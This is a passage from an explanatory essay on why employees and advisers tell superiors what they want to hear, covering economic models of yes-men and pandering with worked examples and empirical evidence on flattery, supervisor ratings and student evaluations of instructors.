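Other news contributed to the rise. Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor, also announced her resignation that day. Bloom and colleagues removed 8 points for the size of the jobs revisions, based on how the index had moved after earlier ones. Of the articles that week that mentioned uncertainty, 18.6% also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau, so in their main estimate they attribute that share of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the dismissal. An earlier study had estimated how investment, industrial production and employment respond to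 the index. Applying its results to a 22-point rise lasting one week gives a loss of about $20 billion in output, compared with the bureau's annual budget of $704 million. Attributing a larger share of the rise to the dismissal gives a loss of $73 billion.

These figures illustrate what distrust could cost, but nobody has observed the loss itself. An article that mentioned both the bureau and uncertainty might have been about the weak job market. Some of the uncertainty may also have come from the new tariffs on dozens of countries that the president had announced the evening before. The calculation applies an estimate for industrial production to the whole economy, most of which is steadier than industry. Erica Groshen, who co-wrote it, is a former head of the bureau, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong. The calculation could also understate the loss, because it counts only one week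 of extra uncertainty and doubts about official figures may last much longer.

The bureau's figures probably stayed free of manipulation because a commissioner has little chance to change them. Career staff collect and process the data, and Matsumoto told senators that he would be the only political appointee there. Protecting the staff from dismissal therefore matters more for the figures than protecting the commissioner.

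That protection is becoming less certain. The administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees, mostly career staff who work on policy, into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which would make them easier to dismiss. Groshen told Mutikani that she feared the category would be extended to the people who compile the statistics. The Slaughter ruling didn't settle whether Congress may protect civil servants from dismissal, so these employees can't yet rely on the courts as Federal Reserve governors can.

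## Why do employees and advisers agree with the person who judges them?

Most employees' pay and promotion depend on a supervisor's opinion of their work, which economists call subjective performance evaluation. A supervisor who knows little about the work may judge it by whether it agrees with what she already believes. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that the resulting pressure to agree can come simply from the firm's need to make people work, even if no one is vain.

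### A boss who can only compare

Suppose a mayor wants to know how many tonnes a bridge can safely carry. She has a rough estimate and pays an engineer for a better one. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains that the model crucially assumes nobody will ever learn more about the true number. The mayor won't load the bridge until it collapses, so she can't pay the engineer for being right. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to inspect the bridge. She therefore pays him more the closer his figure is to hers. This makes him work, because her estimate is loosely tied to the truth and careful measurement brings his figure closer to the truth.

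The problem arises when he has some idea of what she thinks. Suppose his measurement is typically off by 10 tonnes, her estimate by 20, and his guess about her estimate by 10. In units of 10 tonnes, the variances (average squared errors) are 1, 4 and 1. The errors are independent and follow bell curves, and neither person has any other information about the bridge.

He measures 100 tonnes and guesses that she believes 120. To earn the most he has to predict her estimate, and he has two clues to it. His measurement suggests that she is somewhere near 100, with an error variance of 1 + 4 = 5, since both of them may be wrong about the bridge. His guess suggests 120, with an error variance of only 1. Weighting each clue by its precision, as Holmström's employers do, he gives his own measurement one sixth of the weight:

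report = (1/6) × 100 + (5/6) × 120 ≈ 116.7

An honest engineer wouldn't say exactly 100 tonnes either, because the mayor's opinion is weak evidence about the bridge. The engineer's best estimate of the true limit is 103.3 tonnes, so 3.3 tonnes of the deference are statistically justified and the other 13.3 are pandering.

Can't the mayor allow for this, as Holmström's employers allow for effort? She can subtract the average amount of shading, but she doesn't know exactly what he thought she believed, and by leaning on that guess he has made its error a large part of his report. How much she can still learn depends on how well he can read her:

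| Typical error in his guess about her view | Weight on his own measurement | What he reports | Typical error of her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 20.0 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 0.17 | 116.7 | 18.6 tonnes |
| 20 tonnes | 0.44 | 111.1 | 16.1 tonnes |
| 40 tonnes | 0.76 | 104.8 | 12.5 tonnes |
| He has no idea | 1 | 100 | 8.9 tonnes |

The last column applies only if the mayor discounts his report correctly. A boss who takes agreement at face value, as Mao did with inflated harvest reports, does worse. If the mayor believes 120 and treats the report of 116.7 as an honest measurement, she estimates 117.3 and thinks she is probably within 9 tonnes of the truth.

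A boss's best defence against yes-men is to hide her opinion until the report is in. According to a post on Overcoming Bias, real bosses of yes-men do the opposite and make their opinions plain, which the model can't explain. The post offers two conjectures. These bosses may be displaying dominance, or their own superiors may judge them by whether their staff agree with them. The second conjecture fits the argument in *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) that directly monitoring supervisors' decisions can itself create yes-men.

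### Effort or honesty

A manager could try to get better reports from an engineer by paying more for them, but the incentive might have to be much stronger. If he has no idea of her view, he has a strong reason to measure carefully, because each unit by which he reduces his error variance also reduces the expected squared gap between his figure and hers by one unit. If he has some idea of her view and gives his measurement only a sixth of the weight in his report, the same improvement reduces the expected squared gap by only a thirty-sixth of a unit. To make him work as hard as before, she would have to penalise disagreement 36 times as heavily.

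Stronger incentives make him work harder, but they also make his report less honest if he has any scruples for the penalty to overcome. Suppose he also dislikes moving away from his honest estimate of 103.3. If the penalty for disagreeing matters as much to him as this dislike, he reports 110. If it matters 36 times as much, he reports 116.3.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that employees have no reason to lie. In the example, an engineer on a flat salary might measure so carelessly that his typical error is 20 tonnes, as large as that of the mayor's own guess. If he reports his measurement honestly, her final estimate is typically off by 14.1 tonnes, compared with 18.6 when she pays a careful engineer to agree with her. She would prefer the yes-man only if the salaried engineer's typical error exceeded 51 tonnes. But a flat salary only works if his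 promotion doesn't depend on her opinion either, which is hard to arrange in a firm where somebody has to choose whom to promote.

Prendergast and Topel reach a similar conclusion about supervisors who have favourites. They expect firms to make pay less sensitive to performance, allocate rewards through bureaucratic procedures, and attach wages to jobs instead of people. Firms know that such rules can look stupid in a particular case, but the rules leave employees less to gain from a supervisor's goodwill.

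The model also predicts that decisions will be more centralised than in a firm with candid employees. The example suggests one reason. Consulting an honest engineer cuts the mayor's typical error from 20 tonnes to 8.9, while the yes-man cuts it only to 18.6. If asking takes time and money, she may as well decide alone. Her staff's advice is of little use because of how she pays them, though an outsider might think she ignores it out of arrogance.

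Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that effort and honesty have to conflict, and show that a well-designed contract can secure both. In the bridge example, the mayor might do this by asking the engineer for his measurement and his guess about her opinion, then combining them herself with weights of one sixth and five sixths. She would pay him according to how close the result came to her own estimate. If he truthfully says 100 and 120, her formula gives 116.7. That is already the best available prediction of her estimate, so he can't gain by lying, and she learns that he measured 100.

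This is clever, but I wouldn't expect to meet it in many offices.

The mayor has to know how reliable each number is, and she still needs the much steeper penalty to make him work. Honesty is also safe for him only if she never holds the 100 against him, for instance when she next considers promotions.

### What if the truth comes out?

Now suppose that an independent load test might reveal the true limit before the mayor settles the engineer's pay, and that she then judges him against the result. If the chance of a test is 50%, he reports 110. At 90% he reports 104.7, and if a test is certain he gives his honest estimate of 103.3. Earlier, when he could only say "sound" or "unsound", he switched abruptly to honesty when the chance of a test reached about 71%. Here he can shade his number by any amount, so every increase in the chance of a test brings his report closer to his honest estimate.

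Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that markets supply this evidence. Firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so he sees the real problem as lying in government. Block is right that the model shouldn't apply where results are quick and clear, as they are for a salesman. But a firm's profits reflect thousands of decisions and rarely reveal who slanted which estimate. The boss still has to base each employee's pay on her own opinion, and bankruptcy doesn't remove a fault that all of a firm's competitors share.

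An expert may not be candid even when his client is certain to learn the truth before judging him. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show this in *Reputational cheap talk*, where the expert wants to seem well informed. (Economists call advice cheap talk when the adviser can say anything without a direct penalty and the client can't verify it.) In their simplest case, the expert reports honestly only if the client's initial belief is no more extreme than the expert's average accuracy.

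The engineer's average accuracy is 75%, as before. If the mayor starts out 70% sure that the bridge is sound, he will report bad readings. If she starts out 80% sure, he still thinks the bridge is 57% likely to be sound after bad readings. He therefore says "sound" whatever his readings are, because that answer is more likely to prove right. This is mild pandering at most, since he says nothing he thinks is false. But the mayor would badly want to know which readings he got, because the chance that the bridge is unsound is 43% after bad readings and 8% after good ones. Asking him for the readings instead of a verdict doesn't help if he can make them up.

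When the answer is a number, complete honesty is almost never possible in this model. Suppose the mayor expects the bridge to last 20 more years, and the engineer's tests point to 10. If the tests are as reliable as her expectation, his best guess is 15. She will judge the quality of his tests by how close they came to the bridge's actual life, so he wants her to think they pointed to 15. But if she knows this, she won't take "15" literally, and precise figures lose their meaning. He can still be believed if he says only whether the bridge will last longer than she expects or not as long.

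The lost detail benefits nobody, including the engineer, whose reputation is the same on average however he reports. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that payments tied to his report could restore honesty, and might cost less if they also depended on the outcome. They otherwise leave money out of their analysis, but many real advisers could be paid this way.

If the expert knows that he is able, and the mayor expects his final judgement instead of his raw readings, he is also tempted to exaggerate, because abler experts hold more extreme views. Kim and Ryu (2003), in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, find a similar reason for employees to defy their bosses. If only the employee knows how accurate his information is, disobeying an instruction can make him look sure of it. A boss therefore can't assume that employees who disagree with her are telling her the truth.

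### Advisers who fear looking biased

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that if the mayor doubts an adviser's motives more than his ability, he may lie to her even when he wants exactly what she wants.

Suppose she is undecided about whether to repair the bridge or replace it, and asks a consultant whose information is right 75% of the time. She thinks there is an even chance that he is honest. Otherwise he is in the pocket of a construction company and always says "replace". If honest consultants report what they find, her opinion of him changes as follows:

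| His advice | What later proves right | Her belief that he is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Either | 100% |
| Replace | Replace | 43% |
| Replace | Repair | 20% |

An unbiased consultant who says "replace" loses the trust of the person he advises, even when he is right. If she later learns that he was right, she loses less trust in him, but she still doesn't trust him more than she did before, because a biased consultant would have said the same thing.

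An honest consultant might accept this if he cared only about the present bridge, but he also wants her to listen next time. His next recommendation to replace something will raise her confidence that he is right from 50% to 75% if she is sure he is honest, but only to 57% if she thinks there is a 43% chance that he is. So he may recommend repairing a bridge he believes should be replaced, just to be useful later. With these numbers, he is tempted to do this once future decisions matter to him about 12 times as much as this one.

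The lie also fails to achieve its purpose. If honest consultants often say "repair" against their own findings, the mayor learns less about the bridge from that advice. Saying "replace" then becomes more damaging, so biased consultants start to avoid it too. Morris proves that when the future matters enough, the mayor learns nothing about the bridge or the consultant. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist, concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism, and recommends it anyway for fear of seeming racist.

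This differs from Prendergast's problem because the mayor has no opinion about the bridge for the consultant to echo, so hiding her views would make no difference. He conforms instead to her idea of what an honest consultant would say.

Her suspicion also restrains biased consultants, who may sometimes say "repair" to protect their reputations, and it can help her learn whom to trust. Either benefit can outweigh the harm from the honest consultant's lies. Complete silence is certain only when the present decision is minor compared with later ones, so the model gives more reason to worry about a long series of small questions than about a single important one.

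The best remedy is for the consultant to show her evidence, such as photographs of the cracks, because then she doesn't have to trust him. It could also help if she made a binding promise to pay for accurate advice, or chose a consultant who dislikes lying in itself. She might also hire someone who will never advise her again, since he would have no reputation to protect. But a biased consultant would have no reputation to protect either, and would say "replace" every time.

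### When customers walk away

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a service that loses all its value because the provider wants to look good. The standard example is a car mechanic. Half the cars he sees need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, but the customers can't tell which. They think there is an 80% chance that he is honest, and that a dishonest mechanic would replace every engine. Later customers see what he did but not whether the car needed it.

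One new engine lowers customers' trust in the mechanic to 67%, even if the car needed it, while a tune-up proves him honest. If customers stay away when their trust falls below 70%, an honest mechanic who wants to stay in business gives every car a tune-up. But customers don't want a mechanic who does that whatever is wrong with the car, so they stay away and he never gets the chance to prove himself. In *Reputation in Markets*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Wolitzky (2024) classes this model and Morris's as "bad reputation", in which people work hard at the wrong thing.

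The mechanic's customers each care about one repair. Ely and Välimäki show that such losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. For example, a taxi company that will send the mechanic cars for years has reason to accept a few engine replacements while it learns whether he is honest. The same kind of relationship could make Morris's consultant more concerned about his reputation, so it doesn't always prevent bad advice.

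Real customers respond to what a mechanic tells them. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examined vehicle emission inspections in California and found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms that failed more cars overall also attracted less business. This shows that the incentive exists, but the harm falls on different people. The mechanic's caution hurts his own customers, whereas passing a dirty car gives the driver what he wanted and pollutes the air for everyone else.

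### Recommending what the boss will accept

An adviser can pander even if nobody will judge him. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser wants only to get a project approved. He and his boss agree about which project is best, but she could also fund none of them, and then he would gain nothing.

Their example has two projects, say a swimming pool and a playground proposed by a town's parks director. The pool is worth either 1 or 7, and the playground either 4 or 6, with each value equally likely. Only the director knows the true values. The mayor can save the money instead, which is worth 5.2 to her.

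If he always recommends the better project, he proposes the pool only when it is worth 7, so she approves it. He proposes the playground whenever the pool is worth 1. The playground is then worth 5 on average, so she turns it down. The playground is the better project on average (5 versus 4), but the pool looks better once he has recommended it, so Che and colleagues call the pool "conditionally better-looking".

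If the mayor will never approve the playground, the director would rather have a bad pool than nothing. In equilibrium, when the pool is worth 1 and the playground 4, he recommends the pool a third of the time. Because he holds back some of the weaker playgrounds, the ones he proposes are worth 5.2 on average, and the mayor is willing to approve a quarter of them. A playground worth 4 with a one-in-four chance of approval is worth 1 to the director, the same as the bad pool, so he has no reason to change how often he recommends each.

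The mayor can expect 5.75 from this arrangement. If she simply let him choose, she would get 6, because he would always build the better project. She could do slightly better still, about 6.08, by committing herself to approve every pool and one playground in four. He would then have no need to pander, but she would have to keep rejecting three playgrounds in four at random. (The paper gives 6.6 for this last figure, which is correct only if saving the money is itself worth 6.6.)

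A better alternative use for the money can leave her worse off. As its value rises from 5 to 5.5, the director panders more and her expected payoff falls from 6 to 5.5. Above 5.5, she ignores him. In the general model, which allows a continuous range of values, even the best rule she could commit to leaves some pandering. She can implement that rule by giving the decision to a deputy who cares less than she does about saving money.

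Che and colleagues also apply the idea to academic hiring. A committee may decline to recommend a slightly better candidate from a less prestigious university because the dean would probably refuse to fund the post. Tenure for the committee's members wouldn't change its recommendation, because they want the post funded and aren't trying to look clever or unbiased. Guaranteeing the post might change it, since the dean could no longer save the money by rejecting the candidate.

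### Would a second adviser help?

A mayor who distrusts one adviser might ask another. This gives her more information if both are honest, but it doesn't necessarily make either of them more honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts with independent information report as they would alone, even when they care about their standing relative to each other, provided that they simply maximise their expected reputation. If she rewards each adviser for agreeing with the others, as Overcoming Bias notes that a boss in the position Prendergast describes might, they have reason to work out what the others will say instead of studying the bridge.

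Competition can increase pandering. Cummins and Nyman (2013) model employees who compete for a reward by making investment decisions, and find that the contest can lead them to agree too much with preconceived notions. Separate contracts reduce the problem. Che and colleagues suspect that rival proposals would also increase pandering, because each proposal makes it easier for the boss to reject the others.

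Giving one adviser the power to decide works for the parks director, whose only worry was that the mayor would say no. It wouldn't work for the engineer if the mayor still paid him for agreeing with her, because he would post a limit of 116.7 tonnes on the bridge. It also wouldn't work for an honest consultant who cared enough about his reputation. He could repair bridges that ought to be torn down, just to prove that he wasn't working for the construction company.

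## How much do flattery and conformity pay in real workplaces?

Watching people at work reveals little about how much they gain from flattery. An employee who makes tea for her supervisor may want a promotion or may simply be polite, and flatterers have reason to hide their motives. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in rural China that changed whom employees had reason to please, described in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023).

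### The hidden evaluator

Two provincial governments employed 3,785 recent graduates on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Most wanted a permanent post, and about 40% usually get one. Their work was too varied to measure, so the decision on permanent posts depended heavily on a supervisor's opinion.

Each graduate had two supervisors of equal rank, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, and took tasks from both. De Janvry and colleagues randomly picked one of the two as the evaluator, whose score alone would count. In September 2017 they told two thirds of the graduates which supervisor it was, and told the rest only that a random draw at the end of the period would decide. Nobody told the supervisors which of them had been picked. In June 2018 both supervisors scored each graduate, and up to five colleagues did so anonymously.

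The experiment was designed to detect influence activity, which is effort spent on improving the evaluator's opinion rather than the work. Some of this effort is useless to the employer, such as picking up the evaluator's children from school. De Janvry and colleagues also count real work that an employee prioritises because her evaluator will notice it, such as doing his assignments before the other supervisor's. Neither kind is pandering unless the employee also tells the evaluator something she has reason to think is false.

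When graduates knew which supervisor would evaluate them, that supervisor scored them an average of about 0.16 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other supervisor did. The published estimate is 0.31 because it takes supervisor A's lead over supervisor B when A is the evaluator and subtracts A's lead when B is the evaluator, which counts the evaluator's effect twice. The average scores across the whole experiment, 5.19 from evaluators and 5.11 from the other supervisors, are consistent with the smaller figure. Among graduates who didn't know their evaluator, there was no significant gap.

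Workers were about 7 percentage points more likely to get a permanent post for each extra point the evaluator gave them, while the other supervisor's score made no clear difference. At that rate, an extra 0.16 points would raise the chance by about one percentage point. Even this may be too high, because evaluators presumably also give better scores to better workers.

The table shows what changed when graduates didn't know who would evaluate them, with 95% ranges calculated from the published errors:

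| Measure | Effect of hiding the evaluator | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' score (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Other supervisor's score (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| Evaluator's score (1 to 7) | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Monthly pay, all graduates | +49 yuan | 5 to 93 |
| Monthly pay, nurses only | +116 yuan | −6 to 237 |

Evaluators were about as pleased with graduates who didn't know who was evaluating them as with those who did. Colleagues gave higher scores to the graduates who didn't know, by about as much as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Courting the evaluator therefore seems to have gained graduates almost nothing over doing the whole job well, while everyone else noticed what they neglected. Graduates may have courted the evaluator because they overestimated how much it would help, or because one person was easier to please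 than two.

Colleagues were a fairly good check on the supervisors. Most already had permanent posts, so they weren't competing with the graduates, and few graduates expected anyone to ask their colleagues' opinion. Pay was another check, because bonuses depended on things such as attendance and overtime. Nurses earned about 20 yuan per night shift, so their extra pay would equal the pay for nearly six more shifts a month. But the experiment included only 193 nurses, and the range for their extra pay includes zero.

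Graduates who knew that a particular supervisor would evaluate them were 7 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from him. Taken together, though, the three measures of favouring the evaluator's tasks are not statistically significant at the usual level. The evidence on personal favours is weaker still. About 15% of graduates called their relationship with their supervisors the hardest part of the job, and this answer was 3 percentage points less common among those who didn't know which supervisor would evaluate them.

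Some supervisors found out that they were evaluators, which might have made them kinder. But among supervisors whose role the graduates knew, about two thirds said they had learned of it only after scoring, and the gap was almost the same for those two thirds. About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, at similar rates in both groups, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs.

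The experiment lasted only nine months, so graduates might eventually have learned to court both supervisors. The researchers also measured how well graduates worked and for whom, but not whether they told their supervisors the truth, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding the evaluator made anyone more honest.

### Flattery and ratings elsewhere

Most other evidence consists of correlations between how much employees flatter and how well their supervisors rate them. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, pooled results from 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015. Impression management is psychologists' term for trying to control how others see you. The table gives correlations after correction for errors of measurement:

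| Tactic | Interview ratings | Job performance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, favours, agreeing and similar | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Self-promotion and similar | 0.24 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Boasting seems to work better on strangers, who can't compare it with months of work. A correlation of 0.25 is modest. If flattery and ratings follow bell curves, an employee who flatters more than most has a 58% chance of getting a better rating than most, compared with 50% if flattery made no difference.

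The figure of 0.25 is also less certain than it looks, because about nine tenths of the 4,113 people behind it come from one of its four samples. In the other three, the correlation is 0.15 before correction and 0.28 after. Estimates for interviews vary even more. An earlier meta-analysis by Barrick and colleagues, which Peck and Levashina cite, found a correlation of 0.47 between impression management and interview ratings, about twice their own estimate.

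Gordon, in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996), found that flattery had only a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly stronger one on liking, so raters apparently keep the two partly separate. The effects also depended on the tactic and how transparent it was. More flattery may not bring a proportionate reward. *The curvilinear effect of newcomer ingratiation on leader–member exchange* (2025) links a new employee's relationship with a supervisor to the motives the supervisor sees behind the employee's efforts to please.

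A correlation can't show that flattery caused the better rating. Considerate employees may simply be better at their jobs, or supervisors may be friendlier to people whose work they admire and get more compliments in return. One test is whether the advantage also appears in measured output.

Self-monitoring is the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to suit an audience. Across 35 samples, people who did more of it scored slightly higher on measures of job performance, with an overall correlation of 0.12. But the advantage appeared only in supervisors' ratings, not in measures based on outcomes, which suggests that these people made better impressions without doing better work. Self-monitoring is a broader trait than flattery, so this is only indirect evidence about flattery.

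### Generous ratings and favourites

Even without flattery, supervisors' ratings are often a poor guide to who works well, because supervisors can rate people better than they deserve (leniency) or give nearly everyone the same rating (compression). In the Chinese experiment, researchers asked colleagues whether a graduate was among the top 10% of people in the organisation, and on average 71% said yes. The graduates had won their jobs against stiff competition, and most were the only one in their unit, so some may really have been that good. But it is hard to believe that most were. These colleagues were anonymous and had nothing to gain. Supervisors have more reason to be lenient, because they have to face the employee after giving a bad rating.

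If every supervisor added one point to every rating, head office could subtract it, as Holmström's employers subtract the effort they expect. But some supervisors are more generous than others, and no rating can go above the top of the scale. Suppose three employees deserve 4, 5 and 7 out of 7, and their supervisor adds two points to each. They get 6, 7 and 7, so the firm can no longer tell the second from the third, and the second has less reason to improve.

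Favouritism does different damage, because it changes who comes out ahead. In Prendergast and Topel's account, supervisors care more about some subordinates than others and adjust their ratings to match. A simplified example shows why larger bonuses make this worse. Suppose each rating point earns an employee $1,000, and her supervisor likes her enough to value each dollar she gets as much as ten cents of his own. Padding her rating by d points is then worth $100 × d to him. Suppose also that the awkwardness and the risk of questions from above are as bad for him as losing $100 × d². He pads her rating by half a point, which gives her $500 she hasn't earned. If the bonus doubles to $2,000 a point, he pads it by a full point, and she gets $2,000 she hasn't earned.

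This is why Prendergast and Topel expect firms to tie pay only loosely to performance. A firm can't easily take ratings away from supervisors altogether, because they want some authority over their subordinates.

Prendergast and Topel start from the supervisor's feelings, but employees may have to cultivate those feelings before they matter. In the Chinese experiment, evaluators gave graduates from their own home county scores 0.19 points higher, but only when the graduates knew who was evaluating them. A supervisor's fondness for people from home shouldn't depend on what the graduates know, so it seems more likely that graduates used the connection when they had a reason to.

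### Flattering the chief executive

Flattery can win senior managers a seat on another company's board. In studies published between 2006 and 2010, James Westphal and Ithai Stern found that managers and directors who flattered a chief executive and agreed with his opinions were much more likely to get his recommendation for a board on which he served. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) summarises this work and notes that flattery was more effective when it was subtle, for example when a manager presented it as a request for advice.

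Park and colleagues studied how flattery affects the person who receives it. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales above $100 million. They also surveyed directors and senior managers who dealt with the respondents. Their main analysis covers 451 chief executives, and 3,135 of the directors and managers around them answered.

The average respondent admitted to giving the chief executive a slightly exaggerated compliment on his strategic insight 3.6 times over the previous year, and to agreeing with him on a strategic issue 3.3 times without fully sharing his opinion. Records of what advisers privately thought when they agreed are rare.

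Park and colleagues measured a chief executive's overconfidence by subtracting other people's ratings of his judgement and leadership from his own ratings. They measured changes in strategy by how much the company changed its product range, its debt, and its spending on things such as research and advertising over the next two years.

Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.24. When their companies did worse than competitors, the overconfident ones changed strategy less, and performance tended to stay poor. In companies performing well below average, Park and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more flattery ultimately raised the chance of dismissal by 64%.

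The problem seems to have been how flattered chief executives interpreted bad news. They had heard about as much of it as the others, and the people around them did not think they were less able. A chief executive whom everyone praises for his judgement may blame poor results on the economy or on subordinates who carried out his strategy badly.

However, flattery wasn't randomly assigned, and overconfident people may invite it. Park and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for earlier overconfidence among the 313 chief executives with two years of answers, and the results held. Judging by the simple correlations across all the companies, overconfidence accounts for only about a sixth of the link between flattery and unchanged strategy. Flattered chief executives may have kept their strategies for other reasons, such as having too much status for anyone to challenge them.

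The survey has other limits. Fewer than half of the people contacted replied, although a statistical check found no sign that this affected the results. The sample excludes chief executives who left within three years, so it can't show whether flattery contributed to the quickest dismissals. The measure also counts any change of strategy, including changes that would have been mistakes.

Research by Gareth Keeves, Westphal and Michael McDonald, reported in INSEAD Knowledge, suggests that managers who flatter their chief executive also quickly come to resent him. The article gives the example of Albert Dunlap, who was known for intimidating his managers and had to compensate investors for fraud. His managers were quick to help the investigators.

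### Which remedies work?

Hiding which supervisor will evaluate an employee has the strongest evidence behind it and costs very little, but it requires at least two supervisors who know the employee's work. Averaging their scores should have much the same effect. In de Janvry and colleagues' model, an employee cares how much weight she expects each supervisor's opinion to carry, which is one half in either case. An average also depends less on one person's likes and dislikes. The Chinese authorities had preferred a single evaluator to avoid awkward cases in which two leaders disagreed sharply. De Janvry and colleagues also cite Wu's 2017 study of a newspaper, which found that reporters did better work when middle and top editors both took part in editorial decisions.

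Adding colleagues' ratings is riskier than the Chinese results might suggest. Those ratings were informative partly because they didn't count. If they had counted, graduates would have had a reason to court their colleagues too, and colleagues competing for the same promotion would have had a reason to mark each other down.

Peck and Levashina found a correlation of 0.27 between impression management in job interviews and ratings when the interviewer gave the rating, but only 0.11 when an observer did. The lower figure was not statistically significant. Peck and Levashina suggest having one person ask the questions and another score the answers if employers regard impression management as a source of error. But the comparison is between different studies, and the estimates are imprecise enough that the true difference could be small.

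Objective measures are harder to influence with charm, but they often cover only part of a job. Many of the Chinese teachers taught subjects such as art and music, for which their schools set no common exams. Paying nurses for night shifts rewards them for turning up, whether or not they look after patients well.

Some firms use forced rankings, which limit how many employees can receive each grade. This stops supervisors from bunching grades together, but a supervisor can still give the top grades to his favourites, and employees have more reason to flatter him when those grades are scarce. In a laboratory experiment by Johannes Berger, Christine Harbring and Dirk Sliwka (2013), workers produced about 6% to 12% more when supervisors had to give them different grades. The rule did harm when workers could sabotage each other.

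Chief executives need a different remedy because they are the ones receiving the flattery. In Park and colleagues' data, independent boards made no clear difference to how much companies changed strategy, perhaps because outside directors were among the flatterers. Chief executives changed strategy more if they had sought advice from people who weren't their friends or whose careers had been in a different field.

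## What happens when students, patients and customers do the rating?

A student who rates her calculus instructor has sat through his lectures, so she knows better than any dean whether he explained things clearly, but she doesn't know yet whether he has prepared her for engineering. Universities nevertheless use such ratings when deciding whom to keep and promote, and health plans and online marketplaces use patients' and customers' ratings similarly. The raters are the people who should benefit, but they often give their ratings before most of the benefit arrives.

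### Popular instructors and later courses

Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2016) trace the belief that students learn more from highly rated professors to pooled studies that found small to moderate correlations between ratings and achievement. Penn Today's *Zero Correlation Between Evaluations and Learning* reports on a reanalysis that attributed those correlations to small samples and journals' preference for positive results. Comparing instructors is also hard when students choose them, because the best students may seek out the best teachers.

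The US Air Force Academy avoids this last problem by assigning students to instructors at random and requiring them all to take the same later courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, concentrating on introductory calculus, where every class had the same syllabus and exams. Each instructor marked one exam question for the whole course, so a generous marker couldn't raise the scores of his own class alone.

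Carrell and West estimated how much each instructor raised students' marks in calculus and in later courses that build on it. Students tended to give better ratings to instructors who raised calculus marks more (a rank correlation of 0.36) and worse ratings to those who raised later marks more (−0.31). The instructor who raised later marks least ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for raising calculus marks.

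Students of senior professors did worse in calculus than students of junior instructors, but better afterward. All the instructors saw the exam in advance, so the junior ones may have kept to what it would test while the senior ones taught more broadly. Carrell and West say they can only speculate about this.

The tradeoff between present and later marks is less certain than these figures suggest. Carrell and West's direct estimates imply a correlation of about −0.15 between an instructor's effects on the two, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 2008 version of the study, which covered more subjects, called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, a milder result than the one for calculus.

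*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) found a similar pattern among students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. The university randomly assigned them to a class for each compulsory course. When a teacher was one standard deviation better at raising students' later grades, students rated the teaching about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the 50th percentile of ratings to the 31st. Teachers whose students did well in the course's exam got higher ratings. Students filled in the forms before that exam, so they weren't simply thanking teachers for good marks.

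Braga and colleagues explain this by assuming that students rate their own satisfaction, which depends on their marks and how hard they had to work. Suppose one teacher drills students on old exam questions, so that everyone gets 65 marks without effort. Another teaches the subject properly, and each student gets 50 marks plus one for every unit of effort. A student who finds the work hard stops at 60 marks, and the effort bothers her as much as losing 5 marks would, so her satisfaction is 55 and she prefers the drill. An abler student works up to 90 marks, and the effort bothers her as much as losing 20 would, so her satisfaction is 70 and she prefers the demanding teacher.

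The Bocconi data fit this account in two ways. Ratings from classes with more high-ability students agreed better with teachers' effects on later grades, and marks were more spread out in the most effective teachers' classes. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the form asked about the whole course. This suggests mood affected their ratings.

### A study that disagrees, and one that helps explain why

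*Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education* (Warnick, Light and Yim, 2025) found no such penalty for good teaching. It compared students in the same course who had different instructors but had taken similar courses before. At Texas Tech University, instructors with ratings one standard deviation higher were 0.10 standard deviations better at raising students' grades the following semester. Ratings were more closely related to lenient grading (about 0.16), though some instructors may look lenient because they attract better students. Ratings had no relation to instructors' effects on students' later earnings.

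The Air Force study also measured a different outcome. It followed marks in particular required courses, while Warnick and colleagues used students' average grade across whatever they took next, which an instructor could raise by steering students toward easier courses. The Texas method is also less able than random assignment to rule out hidden differences between students. But Texas Tech is much more typical than a military academy, and its result is a reason not to assume that popular teachers generally do harm. Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality* also describes ratings that simply failed to separate effective mathematics instructors from ineffective ones.

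*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) shows how ratings can contain useful information and still mislead. The study used data from the US Naval Academy, which also assigns first-year students to instructors at random. In science and mathematics, a committee marks the common final exam, but the instructor influences the rest of the course grade. This let the researchers distinguish good teaching from lenient marking.

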